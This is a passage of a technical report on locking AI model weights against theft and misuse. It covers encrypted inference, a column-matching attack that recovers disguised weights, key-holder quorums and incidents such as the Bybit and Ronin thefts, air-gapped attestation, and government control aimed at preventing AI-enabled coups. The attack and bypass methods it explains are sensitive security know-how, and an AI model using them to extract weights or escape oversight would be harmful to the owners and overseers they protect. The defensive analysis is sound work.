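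Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for a TEE to keep the weights secret. The host would multiply the encrypted weights by the user's input and get an encrypted answer that only the owner's key could decrypt. A copy of the weights would be useless even if it were stolen while the model was running. The owner would have to decrypt every answer, which would give them tighter control than any lease.

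Calculating with encrypted numbers requires an enormous amount of computation. Each encrypted number takes up much more space than the original, and multiplying two of them involves many ordinary operations. Each operation also adds random noise to the result, so long calculations need extra steps to reduce the noise before it makes the answer wrong. Common schemes handle only addition and multiplication directly, so engineers have to approximate the other functions in a language model.

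*Confidential LLM Inference* puts the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times in both speed and size. Even small image-recognition networks, such as ones that read handwritten digits, took minutes per image. With a 10,000-fold slowdown, a model that normally writes 50 tokens per second would take 200 seconds per token, or about 28 hours for a 500-token answer. Software a hundred times faster would still need two seconds per token. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't prove that the host ran the right calculation.

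*Multi-party computation* splits the weights among several computers so that none of them has the whole model. Suppose a weight is 7 and two servers work with remainders after dividing by 101. One server gets 60 and the other gets 48. Neither number alone reveals the weight, but they add up to 108, which has a remainder of 7. To multiply the weight by an input of 2, each server doubles its own number. The first gets 120, which has a remainder of 19, and the second gets 96. Adding 19 and 96 gives 115, which has a remainder of 14, the correct answer.

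Multiplying by a known input is easy, but a language model also multiplies intermediate results by each other. Those results have to stay divided too, because anyone who saw enough of them could work out the weights. The servers have to exchange messages for each of these multiplications, and they need several rounds of messages to compare two divided numbers. A model repeats these steps in every layer for every token. *Confidential LLM Inference* describes the method as about as impractical as homomorphic encryption. The method also protects the weights only if the servers' operators don't pool their shares.

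### Disguising the weights on an ordinary GPU

A cheaper method is to keep a small secret in the processor's TEE and send disguised weights to an ordinary GPU. The GPU does the heavy multiplication, and the TEE uses the secret to correct the results. Developers designed these schemes mostly for phones and personal computers, whose GPUs have no confidential mode.

Systems that protect only part of a model can be reasonably fast. In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) kept the parts of a model they considered most revealing in a TEE and ran the rest on a GPU. The system produced 8.4 tokens per second, compared with 17.4 on the GPU alone and 1.8 entirely inside the TEE. The test model had only four layers, so the result is weak evidence of how a large model would perform.

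The disguise may not hide the weights, however. ArrowCloak, a scheme from 2025, was supposed to fix a weakness in five earlier ones. Each layer of a model is a table of weights, and the earlier schemes multiplied each column by a secret number and shuffled the columns. This changed the size of the numbers in a column and the column's position, but not the proportions between the numbers. Many companies start from a public model and fine-tune it, which changes those proportions only slightly. An attacker could therefore match each disguised column to its public original.

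ArrowCloak also adds a multiple of a secret *mask* to each column. Suppose a column is (4, 1), the mask is (3, 5), and the TEE doubles the column and adds three times the mask. The GPU receives (17, 17). For the input (1, 2), the calculation goes like this:

1. The GPU computes 1 × 17 + 2 × 17 = 51.
2. The TEE multiplies the same input by the mask, which gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13.
3. The TEE subtracts three times 13 from 51, which leaves 12, and halves it to get 6.
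4. This is the right answer, because 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6.

The method takes little computation because the TEE can use the 13 to correct every column in the layer. The shared mask also makes the scheme breakable.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that recovered the weights without attacking the TEE or querying the model. ArrowCloak shifts all of a layer's columns, which can number in the thousands, along the same line. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main direction in a set of data, reveals that line. The attacker removes the component along it from the disguised columns and from the public model's columns, matches the two sets, and works out how much the TEE scaled and shifted each column.

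The attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns in each of six tests. Copies of three text and image classifiers gave the same answers as the originals 94 to 99.5% of the time, and their accuracy was within 1.59 percentage points of the originals'.

ArrowCloak's designers had argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that some modern encryption relies on. Proving this required showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equations to resemble that problem, which proves nothing about how hard ArrowCloak is to break.

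Using more masks protects the model better, but correcting for them can take more computation than running the whole layer inside the TEE. With 64 masks, a copy of BERT, a small language model, agreed with the original on 95.5% of test inputs. With 512 masks, agreement fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve on a test with two possible answers. Many of BERT's layers are tables of 768 by 768 numbers. For a layer of that size, correcting for 512 masks takes about 786,000 multiplications per input, while computing the whole layer inside the TEE would take about 590,000.

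The main attack needs the public model that the secret one started from, so it would work against a company's private fine-tune of Kimi K3 but not against a frontier model trained from scratch. The disguise may still be unsafe for a model trained from scratch, because ArrowCloak has no valid proof of security and another attack might work without a public original. Confidential mode has been broken too, but its encryption uses well-studied ciphers, and most of the successful attacks exploited the hardware and firmware around them.

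### Scrambling the memory layout

*CloakLM* proposes a software defense for the plaintext weights in a GPU's memory. Standard software stores a model's layers in long, continuous stretches, so someone who copies the memory can easily reassemble the model. *CloakLM* shuffles the layers, scatters their contents across the memory in two-megabyte pieces, and periodically moves the pieces. It also fills the link between the processor and the GPU with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

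In the paper's tests, an attacker with a copy of the memory could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of an ordinary model in about eight hours. With the scrambling, the attacker could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. Each shuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and shuffling once every 1,000 steps had a negligible effect on speed.

*CloakLM* describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". It is meant to defend against an outsider who gets at the memory through neighboring equipment, and it assumes that the server's operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy. A host operator who controls them can look up where each piece went, so the defense can't replace confidential mode when the host is the suspected thief.

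Even against that outsider, the test was fairly weak. The attacker tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. Each piece still contains about a million 16-bit weights in plaintext, so a better attacker might match the pieces to a public model, much as Liu and colleagues did with ArrowCloak's columns.

An owner could in principle add the scrambling to a GPU in confidential mode, in case someone finds a way to read its memory. The tests used L40S GPUs, which have no confidential mode, so the overhead of combining the two is unknown. The owner would probably have to drop the dummy traffic, because it relies on spare capacity in the link to the GPU, and confidential mode already slows that link.

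## How does control of the keys fail?

Even with perfect hardware, people and institutions have to look after an encrypted model's keys. Everyone can lose access to a key, which makes the model permanently unusable if no other copy exists, or someone who shouldn't have the key can gain control of it. Rules that reduce one of these risks often increase the other.

### A lost share

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of encryption researchers, had to void an election because it couldn't decrypt the result. Its members had spent a month voting to fill seven positions, according to heise online's *WTF*. The voting system, Helios, needed all three trustees to decrypt the tally, and one had lost their private key.

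*When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), a mailing-list post, reproduces the announcement in which the association called the loss of the key "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said it was technically impossible to obtain the election result. The association had required all three trustees to decrypt the result so that no two of them could collude. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the new election would need only two of the three. One lost key would no longer block the count, but two trustees could collude.

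The IACR could vote again, but the owner of a locked model who had destroyed the unencrypted weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise, would have to repeat the training if the key were lost.

The remaining holders can replace a lost signing key or key share if there are still enough of them to reach the threshold, so a quorum that requires every holder can't recover from even one loss. When a key service counts signed approvals, the other holders can vote to register a new signing key for the person who lost theirs. When the key is divided into shares, they can issue new shares.

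### How many approvals to require

Suppose three key holders each have a 5% chance of being unavailable, independently of one another. A 3-of-3 quorum needs all three to respond, so it fails 14.3% of the time (1 − 0.95³).

A 3-of-5 quorum fails only if at least three of the five are unavailable. There are ten ways to pick the three who are missing, each with a probability of 0.05³ × 0.95², and together they come to 0.113%. The chance that four or five are missing adds 0.003%, for a total of about 0.12%.

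The same arithmetic applies to corruption. If an attacker has a 5% chance of being able to bribe, threaten or hack each holder, independently of the others, the chance of capturing all three members of a 3-of-3 quorum is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. In a 3-of-5 quorum the attacker needs any three of the five, so the chance is again about 0.12%. Adding two holders therefore makes the quorum about 120 times less likely to be stuck but nine times more likely to be captured.

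| Quorum | Chance that too few holders are available | Chance that an attacker controls enough holders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

By these figures, the IACR's change from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 made a failed count 20 times less likely and collusion 58 times more likely. That trade-off makes sense for a society whose trustees are more likely to be careless than to collude.

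For a dangerous model, theft is usually worse than a delay, which favors a 4-of-5 quorum. If holders are unavailable only because they're asleep or on a plane, the owner waits a few hours in 2.3% of cases. But if two of the five shares are lost, everyone is locked out permanently. The remaining three holders can't vote in a replacement, because changing the membership has to be at least as hard as releasing the key. A 4-of-5 quorum is therefore a good choice only if somebody regularly checks that all five holders still have working keys.

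Small risks also build up over time. If each share has a 5% chance of being lost in a given year and nobody replaces lost shares, each holder has a 14.3% chance of having lost theirs after three years, and a 3-of-5 quorum has a 2.3% chance of having too few shares left. If the holders replace missing shares every year, the quorum's risk over three years falls to 0.35%. Leaving shares unreplaced also helps an attacker who collects them one at a time. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira propose replacing the shares regularly for this reason in *REACTIVE*, a paper about election trustees.

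### Approvers who see the wrong thing

In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean state. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to approve each transaction, and the thieves got those approvals without stealing anyone's signing key.

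*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how thieves altered the web page where Bybit's staff approved transactions. They did this by getting into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the page. The altered page worked normally for everyone except Bybit's staff. When a Bybit signer approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, the page submitted a different transaction for signature.

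That transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the thieves had written, which they then used to empty the wallet. The equivalent for a locked model would be a request that looked like permission to start one more server but changed the key service's code or policy.

Requiring three signers added little protection because all of them used the compromised page, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out. A signer can also check a request on a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signing key and has its own screen. But when Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what such devices would have shown, the genuine and malicious requests both consisted mostly of long strings that people can't read. The most telling difference was the type of operation, and even that might not have seemed odd, because Bybit had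 legitimately approved the same type five weeks earlier.

Bybit (2025) announced that outside investigators had found no compromise of its systems. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) relayed a finding that the wallet's contracts had no known flaws. Both organizations had reputations to protect, but both statements can be true. The signing keys were safe and the quorum software counted the approvals correctly, but the signers didn't know what they were approving.

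Key holders for a model would be at least as easy to deceive. They approve a measurement, which is a long string of letters and digits, and a tampered approval page could show them the right string while having them sign a different one. Each holder should compute the measurement from their own build of the program and compare it with the one shown on their signing device. That device should not run software from the company that supplies the approval page.

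Rivas and colleagues also blame the wallet for being too flexible. Bybit needed only to send money, but the wallet accepted almost any instruction, including one to replace its own program. A wallet limited to transfers could have shown each request in plain language. They suggest adding a separate service that checks every transaction against fixed rules. A key service could likewise accept release requests only in a fixed form containing the five items that an approval should name, and require a different procedure for changing its rules. If rule changes took effect only after a week, a key holder who had been tricked into approving one would have time to notice.

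### Going around the quorum

An attacker may not need the key holders. Anyone allowed to edit the key service's policy "can technically decrypt" the model without breaking the cipher or forging an attestation, as in the earlier example of a hijacked cloud account.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways an attacker can get this access, including deception, a compromised workstation, a leaked access token, and recruitment of an insider. A bad rule can also expose the key without any takeover. If an engineer adds an exception that lets a test server outside the TEE decrypt, and forgets to remove the exception, anyone who controls that server can get the key.

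More people can usually edit the policy than are listed as editors. They include anyone who can reset an editor's password, give themselves permission to edit, or install new software on the key service.

An owner can measure the strength of a quorum by listing every route to the key and finding the fewest people needed to complete any of them. If a release needs three of five key holders but one administrator can edit the policy, one person is enough. With the same 5% chance that each person is corrupted, the administrator's access raises the chance of capture from 0.12% to 5.1%, roughly what it would be if one person held the key.

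A dishonest holder can also get around the others before the first vote, while the group is generating its key. In a joint key generation, each holder picks a secret number and publishes another number computed from it. Multiplying the published numbers gives the group's public key. Using powers of 2 modulo 23, as in the earlier example of threshold decryption:

1. Two honest holders publish 16 and 18, which multiply to 288, leaving 12.
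2. The third holder waits to see both numbers, picks 7 as the private key they would like the group to have, and calculates the matching public key, 2⁷, which leaves 13.
3. The third holder publishes 3, because 12 × 3 is 36, which leaves 13.

Everyone accepts 13 as the group's public key, but the third holder knows the private key and can decrypt alone. Cryptographers have known about such attacks for decades. To prevent them, each holder must prove that they know the secret behind the number they publish. With realistically large numbers, the cheat can't do this because they worked out the 3 backward. Even so, Benaloh and colleagues found that one of the few published methods for generating a threshold key for elections was insecure when most of the holders were dishonest. Belenios, a voting system that cites the method, wasn't affected because it used a different check.

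### An old key with too much power

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so it didn't need anyone's password. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, attributes the theft's reach to a series of ordinary failures.

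Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft still replaced keys of this type by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff when an active key was too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it open the accounts of companies and government departments too.

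Microsoft never found out how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the attackers had a quantum computer. In September 2023 it published a blog post saying the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realized it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, a month after the first known break-in. It noticed because it had paid for a premium license that included a detailed log of mailbox access and had written its own alert for unusual entries.

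A locked model depends on several signing keys that could fail in this way, including the attestation keys in the chips, the keys that the holders vote with, and the key that signs lease renewals. An old key for signing software updates would be particularly dangerous if the key service accepted any program with a valid signature instead of requiring a specific measurement. The owner should keep a list of these keys with an expiry date for each, and have the key service reject expired ones automatically. Testing what each key can open would also help, since Microsoft's software did not enforce the written rule that limited the stolen key to consumer accounts.

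The outage in 2021 makes Microsoft's decision easier to understand. Replacing a key can break a service that millions of people use, while keeping the old one causes no visible harm until someone steals it. A model's owner will be tempted to keep old keys too after the first failed key change, so key holders outside the company should be able to see when a change is overdue. They should also receive the key service's log directly, because the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft lacked the records to determine how or when the theft occurred.

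### Key holders who fail together

All the percentages in the table are based on the assumption that key holders fail independently. Real key holders often share an employer, a superior, a country or a software supplier, so one event can affect several of them.

Requiring several keys gives less protection when one company holds several of them, as a theft from Ronin, a blockchain for an online game, shows. Moving money off Ronin required signatures from five of nine validators, which are computers that each hold a signing key. In March 2022 an attacker got five of the keys and took 173,600 ether (a cryptocurrency) and 25.5 million digital dollars, and nobody noticed for six days. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, four of the five keys belonged to validators run by Sky Mavis, the company behind the game.

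If nine independent holders each have a 5% chance of corruption, the chance of losing five is 0.003%. If Sky Mavis's four validators are instead treated as one target with a 5% chance of corruption, and each of the other five validators has the same chance, the chance of capture rises to 1.1%, about 340 times higher. An attacker still needs five signatures but can get them with two break-ins, one at Sky Mavis and one at any other validator.

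A shared superior is worse if that person is the threat. A chief executive who wants an unrecorded deployment can order three employees to approve it, and each risks their job by refusing. Each holder's probability of corruption is then no longer 5%, and the probabilities are far from independent. A shared jurisdiction creates a similar risk because a court or government can compel everyone within its reach at once, possibly under an order that forbids them to talk about it.

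Shared software is the easiest connection between key holders to overlook. The Bybit thieves deceived every signer by altering one web page. Benaloh and colleagues report that election trustees typically all use the same software, usually supplied by the authority they are supposed to be watching, and that many just press the buttons they are told to press. If the authority asked for an extra decryption, probably nobody would notice.

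Adding more key holders doesn't protect against a failure that compromises all of them at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a tampered update compromises every holder's signing device. The chance that an attacker captures the quorum is then 1.01% for 3-of-3, 1.1% for 3-of-5 and 1.003% for 5-of-9. The owner would do better to spend money on a second signing program from a different supplier.

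Benaloh and colleagues describe how Switzerland's online voting system uses four keys, which Swiss Post holds on four machines. Each machine runs a different operating system, so a flaw in one operating system shouldn't expose all four keys. But the teams in charge of the machines all seem to answer to Swiss Post. The cantons that run the elections generate further keys, which may partly make up for the teams' lack of independence from each other.

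In a k-of-n quorum, a party that influences k holders can release the key, and one that influences more than n−k can block its release. In a 3-of-5 quorum, either takes three holders, so no employer, superior, country or supplier should influence more than two. The owner of the weights has to check each kind of influence separately, because five people from five organizations could still all use one supplier's approval app.

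In a 5-of-9 quorum, no party should control more than four key holders. Sky Mavis controlled exactly four, so one extra permission was enough to defeat the quorum.

### Overrides, backups and succession

The attacker got that fifth signature through a validator run by Axie DAO, another organization connected with the game. Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis access in November 2021 while the two worked together, and withdrew most of it the next month. ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency* reports that the attacker used the access that remained.

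The operators of a locked model will want similar exceptions. If a power failure stops every server at night and only two of five key holders answer the phone, someone will propose an emergency account that can release the key without the others. An attacker would then target that account instead of the quorum, perhaps after causing the emergency. A safer design lets one duty officer cut off access in an emergency, for example by refusing lease renewals, but still requires the full quorum to release the key. Any temporary exception should have an expiry date that the key service enforces, so that nobody has to remember to withdraw it.

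Backups can reduce the number of trustees needed to use the keys, even if the quorum rule stays the same. Benaloh and colleagues give an example in which three trustees around a table each hand a copy of their key to the person on their left. This protects against a single loss, but any two trustees now have all three keys between them, so the real threshold drops from three to two. Under the same assumptions as before, this raises the chance of capture from 0.0125% to 0.73%.

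The people running a system also have a reason to collect copies of the keys. If an election volunteer loses a key and nobody can finish the count, the public will blame the organizer and the technology supplier more than the volunteer. Benaloh and colleagues argue that this gives both of them a strong incentive to arrange the procedure so that they get a copy of every key, even if they don't want to read anyone's vote. An AI company would face the same pressure over a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

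Something similar happened in a small election in Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022. The trustees were ordinary citizens who used devices with preinstalled software. Each device required its trustee's fingerprint, and the system could work without some of the trustees. Even so, the organizers exported the keys to thumb drives in case a device failed, and put the drives in the same safe as the devices, under the election administrator's control. Anyone who could open the safe may have been able to get around the fingerprint check. The stakes were low because there were only 113 ballots, but a company in a hurry could easily make the same arrangement.

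If the owner keeps backups of the keys, the backups need protection at least as strong as the originals. Each holder of a key share can keep an encrypted backup of it somewhere the owner can't reach. If all the backups are in one vault, whoever controls it has the whole key.

Control can also fail more slowly, as key holders change jobs, fall ill or die, and as organizations close. If two members of a 3-of-5 quorum leave and nobody replaces them, the remaining three must all agree every time, and the chance of being stuck goes back up from 0.12% to 14.3%. Holders of a divided key can remove a former member and add a new one without rebuilding the key. Benaloh and colleagues note that removing a member leaves the threshold unchanged, so each removal makes the group more fragile until someone new joins.

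An attacker can also exploit the replacement procedure. In the system that Benaloh and colleagues propose for elections, TEEs hold the shares, and an administrator could falsely report one as broken to exclude it. When people hold the shares, the easiest method is to control appointments. If a seat belongs to "the head of security" rather than a named person, a chief executive can dismiss a head of security who refuses and appoint one who agrees. Replacing three holders this way is enough to capture a 3-of-5 quorum without persuading any of the original holders. The remaining holders should approve each new member and confirm the person's identity themselves first, instead of relying on the company's email. A waiting period before a new member's first vote would also make it harder to replace several people quickly.

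### What revocation can't undo

An owner who discovers that someone has misused a key can revoke access to a locked model by removing a program from the approved list, deleting a key holder's vote, or disabling the wrapping key. These steps prevent future key releases, but they don't affect anyone who already has the plaintext weights, because that person no longer needs the key service.

Microsoft invalidated the stolen signing key on June 24, 2023. It also had to clear stored data from other systems so that credentials derived from the key would stop working. This seems to have worked, since Microsoft almost immediately saw the group trying to get back in with phishing emails. But the group still had about 60,000 emails it had already downloaded from the State Department.

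Stored data can also delay revocation for a model. A backup key service might still have an outdated policy, so an owner who revokes a program should wait for leases to expire and confirm that every copy of the key service has the new policy.

Stolen money is sometimes easier to pursue than stolen weights. After the Bybit theft, the FBI published the addresses that held the stolen funds and asked exchanges to block transactions from them. Blocking transactions could work because a thief usually has to use somebody else's system to spend cryptocurrency, whereas someone with a plaintext model can run it on their own computers without anyone else's cooperation.

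Revocation is therefore useful only before the weights get out, which leaves little time. The Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days and the email intrusion for about a month, while a file the size of Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours to copy over a fast connection. A thief who already has the encrypted files needs only the 32-byte data key. After its theft, Ronin planned a new system that would hold very large withdrawals until a person approved them. A key service can likewise hold any unusual request, such as one for an old model, a new machine or a ninth copy, until the key holders have reviewed it, because an alarm after the key is released would come too late to prevent the loss.

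## Could it work inside a government or military?

A chief executive who wants to deploy a model without a record still has to worry about courts, regulators and the police, but a head of government may control some of them. A head of government may also command the soldiers who guard the server room, employ its administrators, and have authority over most of the people qualified to hold a key.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain why this matters in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organization Forethought. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove that check. The report warns that leaders could deploy AI systems loyal only to them, that someone could build hidden loyalties into a system, and that a small group could gain exclusive access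 to the most powerful capabilities.

The lock mainly addresses exclusive access. If starting a model requires consent from someone outside a leader's circle, the circle can't secretly run thousands of copies to plan a takeover. The lock does little about hidden loyalties, because key holders approve a hash of the model's files and can't tell from it how the model will behave. The lock also doesn't stop the official deployment of a model that obeys only the leader, if the key holders approve it.

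Someone independent of the leader must also be able to check that the lock is real. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that security for weights holds against insiders only if another party can verify it. The paper suggests keeping the weights in a few physical locations, which would also give that party fewer buildings to watch.

### Checking attestations on a disconnected network

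Some government networks are *air-gapped*, meaning they have no connection to the internet. In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for running language models this way, citing concerns about data sovereignty, security and privacy. But attestation normally relies on the chipmaker's online services. A key service needs a certificate showing the chip is genuine, data on which security versions are current, and a *revocation list* of certificates the chipmaker no longer trusts.

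Staff can carry this material in by hand. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for operators of TDX servers, describes a procedure for air-gapped sites:

1. A tool on the isolated server writes the server's identifying data to a file.
2. Staff carry the file to a computer with internet access and send it to Intel.
3. Intel returns a certificate for the server, along with current security data and revocation lists.
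4. Staff carry these back and load them into a local store, which the site uses instead of Intel's online service.

The server has to be registered again after a factory reset, a processor swap or certain security updates. The security data and revocation lists expire 30 days after download, so somebody has to make a trip to fetch new copies at least once a month.

AMD's chips need similar deliveries. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes a commercial system that rejects every attestation if it has no current revocation list. It accepts a new list only if AMD signed it, it hasn't expired, and it isn't older than the list already stored. The system also has an emergency override that suspends revocation checks. On a locked model's key service, one administrator with that override could admit a chip whose attestation key someone had stolen, so using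 the override should require a vote of the key holders.

GPU attestation depends more on the manufacturer. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, a customer can check a GPU's attestation on its own machine, but the software still gets reference measurements and certificate status from NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product for air-gapped sites that keeps this data on the premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get Trust Outpost.

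Disconnection also delays revocation. If a site downloads its data on June 1 and the manufacturer revokes a stolen key on June 2, the site could go on accepting that key until the data expires on July 1. Intel describes delaying these updates as one way to give operators a grace period for installing fixes. A ministry could also delay them to keep using a compromised chip, and could try to hide the expiry by setting back the key service's clock.

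To prevent this, the outside key holders can get the data directly from the manufacturer and deliver it with a signed statement of the date. The key service can then count forward from that date using the processor's steady counter, and refuse to release keys after a restart until it receives a new statement.

### When contact is lost

A key service inside the isolated network can renew leases automatically, but the ministry controls the building around it. If outside key holders have to sign the renewals, a courier can carry requests out and signed replies back. If the courier comes every 30 days and each lease lasts 45 days, the servers can keep running if the courier is up to 15 days late, but the holders may have to wait up to 45 days for a model they no longer approve of to stop.

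A war could interrupt contact for longer than that. If the model stops when its lease ends, an enemy can switch it off by cutting communications. Letting it keep running would prevent this, but a leader could then escape oversight just by cutting the cable, and no lease length solves both problems.

One compromise is to give a weaker model a long lease and the most dangerous model a short one. An isolated base would keep some AI support, but the model most useful for seizing power would stop working first. The military would have to plan on having only the weaker model in a long crisis, and it might refuse.

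### RAND's isolated data centers

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that run trained models at SL5, RAND's highest security level. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 as a whole to be unachievable. It now concludes that these facilities can be built with proven technologies, although their job is narrower because they don't train models.

The design relies on strict separation and simple components:

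- *Partitioning* divides the facility into zones, so that a break-in at one zone doesn't expose the others.
- *Data diodes* are links that can carry data in only one direction. For example, an optical fiber can have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other.
- *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification in every possible case. RAND uses it for the protocols that connect the zones, and recommends formal methods for other critical components.

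A model behind data diodes needs at least one in each direction, because requests have to go in and answers have to come out. A speed limit on the outgoing diode would slow any leak of the weights through it. At one megabit per second, enough for roughly 30,000 tokens of text each second, copying out Kimi K3's weights would take 144 days.

Diodes fit less well with attestation, because the key service has to send a nonce and receive a reply. SERDP-ESTCP, a US Defense Department technology program, found that diodes may not suit systems that need a two-way connection. But a diode could work well for oversight by carrying the key service's log out to inspectors, who would see each release of the key but couldn't send anything back into the network.

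RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. With fixed software, key holders would rarely have to approve a new measurement, but flaws would take longer to fix.

The facilities are meant to stop foreign states. A government that owns a facility chooses its guards and can order changes to the building, so the design would restrain that government only if outsiders controlled the keys and could inspect the site.

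Two other proposals deal more directly with a hostile host. One, from Gekker and colleagues, is a *secure weight module*, a device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant boundary, with no general-purpose software. It ranked eighth in importance in their agenda. Such a device could remove much of the advantage the host gets from owning the building, but it is still only a proposal.

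*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies less on the operator's chips. The operator commits to records of the computations it runs, and inspectors repeat a random sample on several kinds of trusted hardware. If 1% of the records were false, a sample of 500 would include at least one false record more than 99% of the time. The design adds air-gapping and physical monitoring to make evasion harder. Inspectors could detect an unapproved model in a monitored data center, but not in one they don't know about.

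### Dividing the votes among institutions

A government could give key holders' votes to different branches of the state. The answers below mostly follow US arrangements:

| Key holder | Can the executive dismiss them? | Who can compel or pressure them? | What if they block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive official | Usually | Their superiors | The executive can already stop the model without a vote |
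| Legislator | No | Party leaders, who can often reassign committee seats | A political dispute could stop a defense system |
| Judge | No, removal takes impeachment | Higher courts | The courts become responsible for a military decision |
| Inspector general | Often | The president or agency head | An official with no command role could stop a military system |
| Vendor | No, but the government can cancel its contracts | Courts, and the government under emergency powers | A private company could stop a state's system |

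The executive can block the key's release without a vote, because whoever runs the servers can turn them off. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that the platform operator can also block the network or refuse to start the virtual machine. Giving the executive a vote therefore matters mainly because that vote counts toward releasing the key.

Inspectors general could hold keys, since their job is to investigate the government from within, but a leader who can dismiss and replace them effectively controls their votes. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general.

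A government can also use secrecy to remove someone less visibly. In the United States, the executive grants and revokes most security clearances, so it can exclude a vendor's engineer without dismissing anyone. Members of Congress and federal judges don't need clearances, but their staff do, and few of them could reproduce a software build without technical help.

Suppose the five key holders are the defense minister, an inspector general, the legislature's majority leader, the opposition leader, and a judge. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the minister, a newly appointed inspector general, and a majority leader from the president's party could release the key. A 4-of-5 rule would also require the judge or the opposition leader, but any two holders could then block a release.

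A key service that counts votes can also require particular combinations of holders, such as the minister plus either the judge or the opposition leader. A release could then go ahead without the other two holders, but an attacker would need to corrupt only two people. The vendor, which understands the software best, could vote on changes to it but not on individual releases, which would limit the vendor's power over daily use.

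Holders in different branches may still work in the same few buildings. A missile strike on the capital could kill several of them, so each needs a successor in another city, chosen under rules that the executive can't change alone.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

The closest precedent is the *permissive action link*, a coded lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. American inspectors visiting NATO bases had found foreign pilots sitting in planes that were loaded with American nuclear weapons and ready to take off. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

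With the lock, someone could have a weapon but be unable to use it. Early versions had codes of a few digits, and some let the military give two people half the code each. Later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock. The armed forces resisted the locks for years, but came to accept them partly because locked weapons could be spread across more sites, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture. Locked models could similarly appeal to a military because it could place them at distant bases or with allies.

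Installing a lock didn't ensure that people used it well. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had for years set the unlock code for its land-based missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denies this. The Navy left permissive action links off its submarine weapons, where communication is difficult and capture is unlikely. It relied instead on procedures that involved most of the crew, and later added a separate control system. Commanders of isolated units would probably resist a lease on an AI model too.

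The analogy fails because nobody can copy a warhead. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, but that is enough if the weapon disables itself after a few wrong guesses. A thief who could copy the warhead could try a different code on each of 10,000 copies. Anyone can copy encrypted weights, so their protection depends on a key that is too long to guess, rather than on a limit on guesses. A 32-byte key has about 10^77 possible values.

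Mistakes are also harder to reverse than they are with weapons, which soldiers can relock after unlocking. Nobody can relock a plaintext copy of a model, and a thief can duplicate it thousands of times, which is not possible with a stolen warhead.

The two locks would also restrain different people. Permissive action links prevent a pilot, an ally or a general from using a nuclear weapon without authorization from above, but they don't limit the US president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. A quorum over a model would have to restrain the top of the government, and the nuclear precedent is no evidence that a state would accept that.

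### Legal orders to cloud companies and chipmakers

A government may be able to order a company to help it bypass these protections. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* cites national security letters, which are US government demands for records that come with a gag order. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023, which shows that secret demands are routine. But the law limits the letters to certain kinds of records, so the figure is weak evidence that they could force a company to hand over signing keys.

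Courts can force a company to hand over its encryption keys. A US court did this in 2013 to Lavabit, an encrypted email service, and its owner shut the service down.

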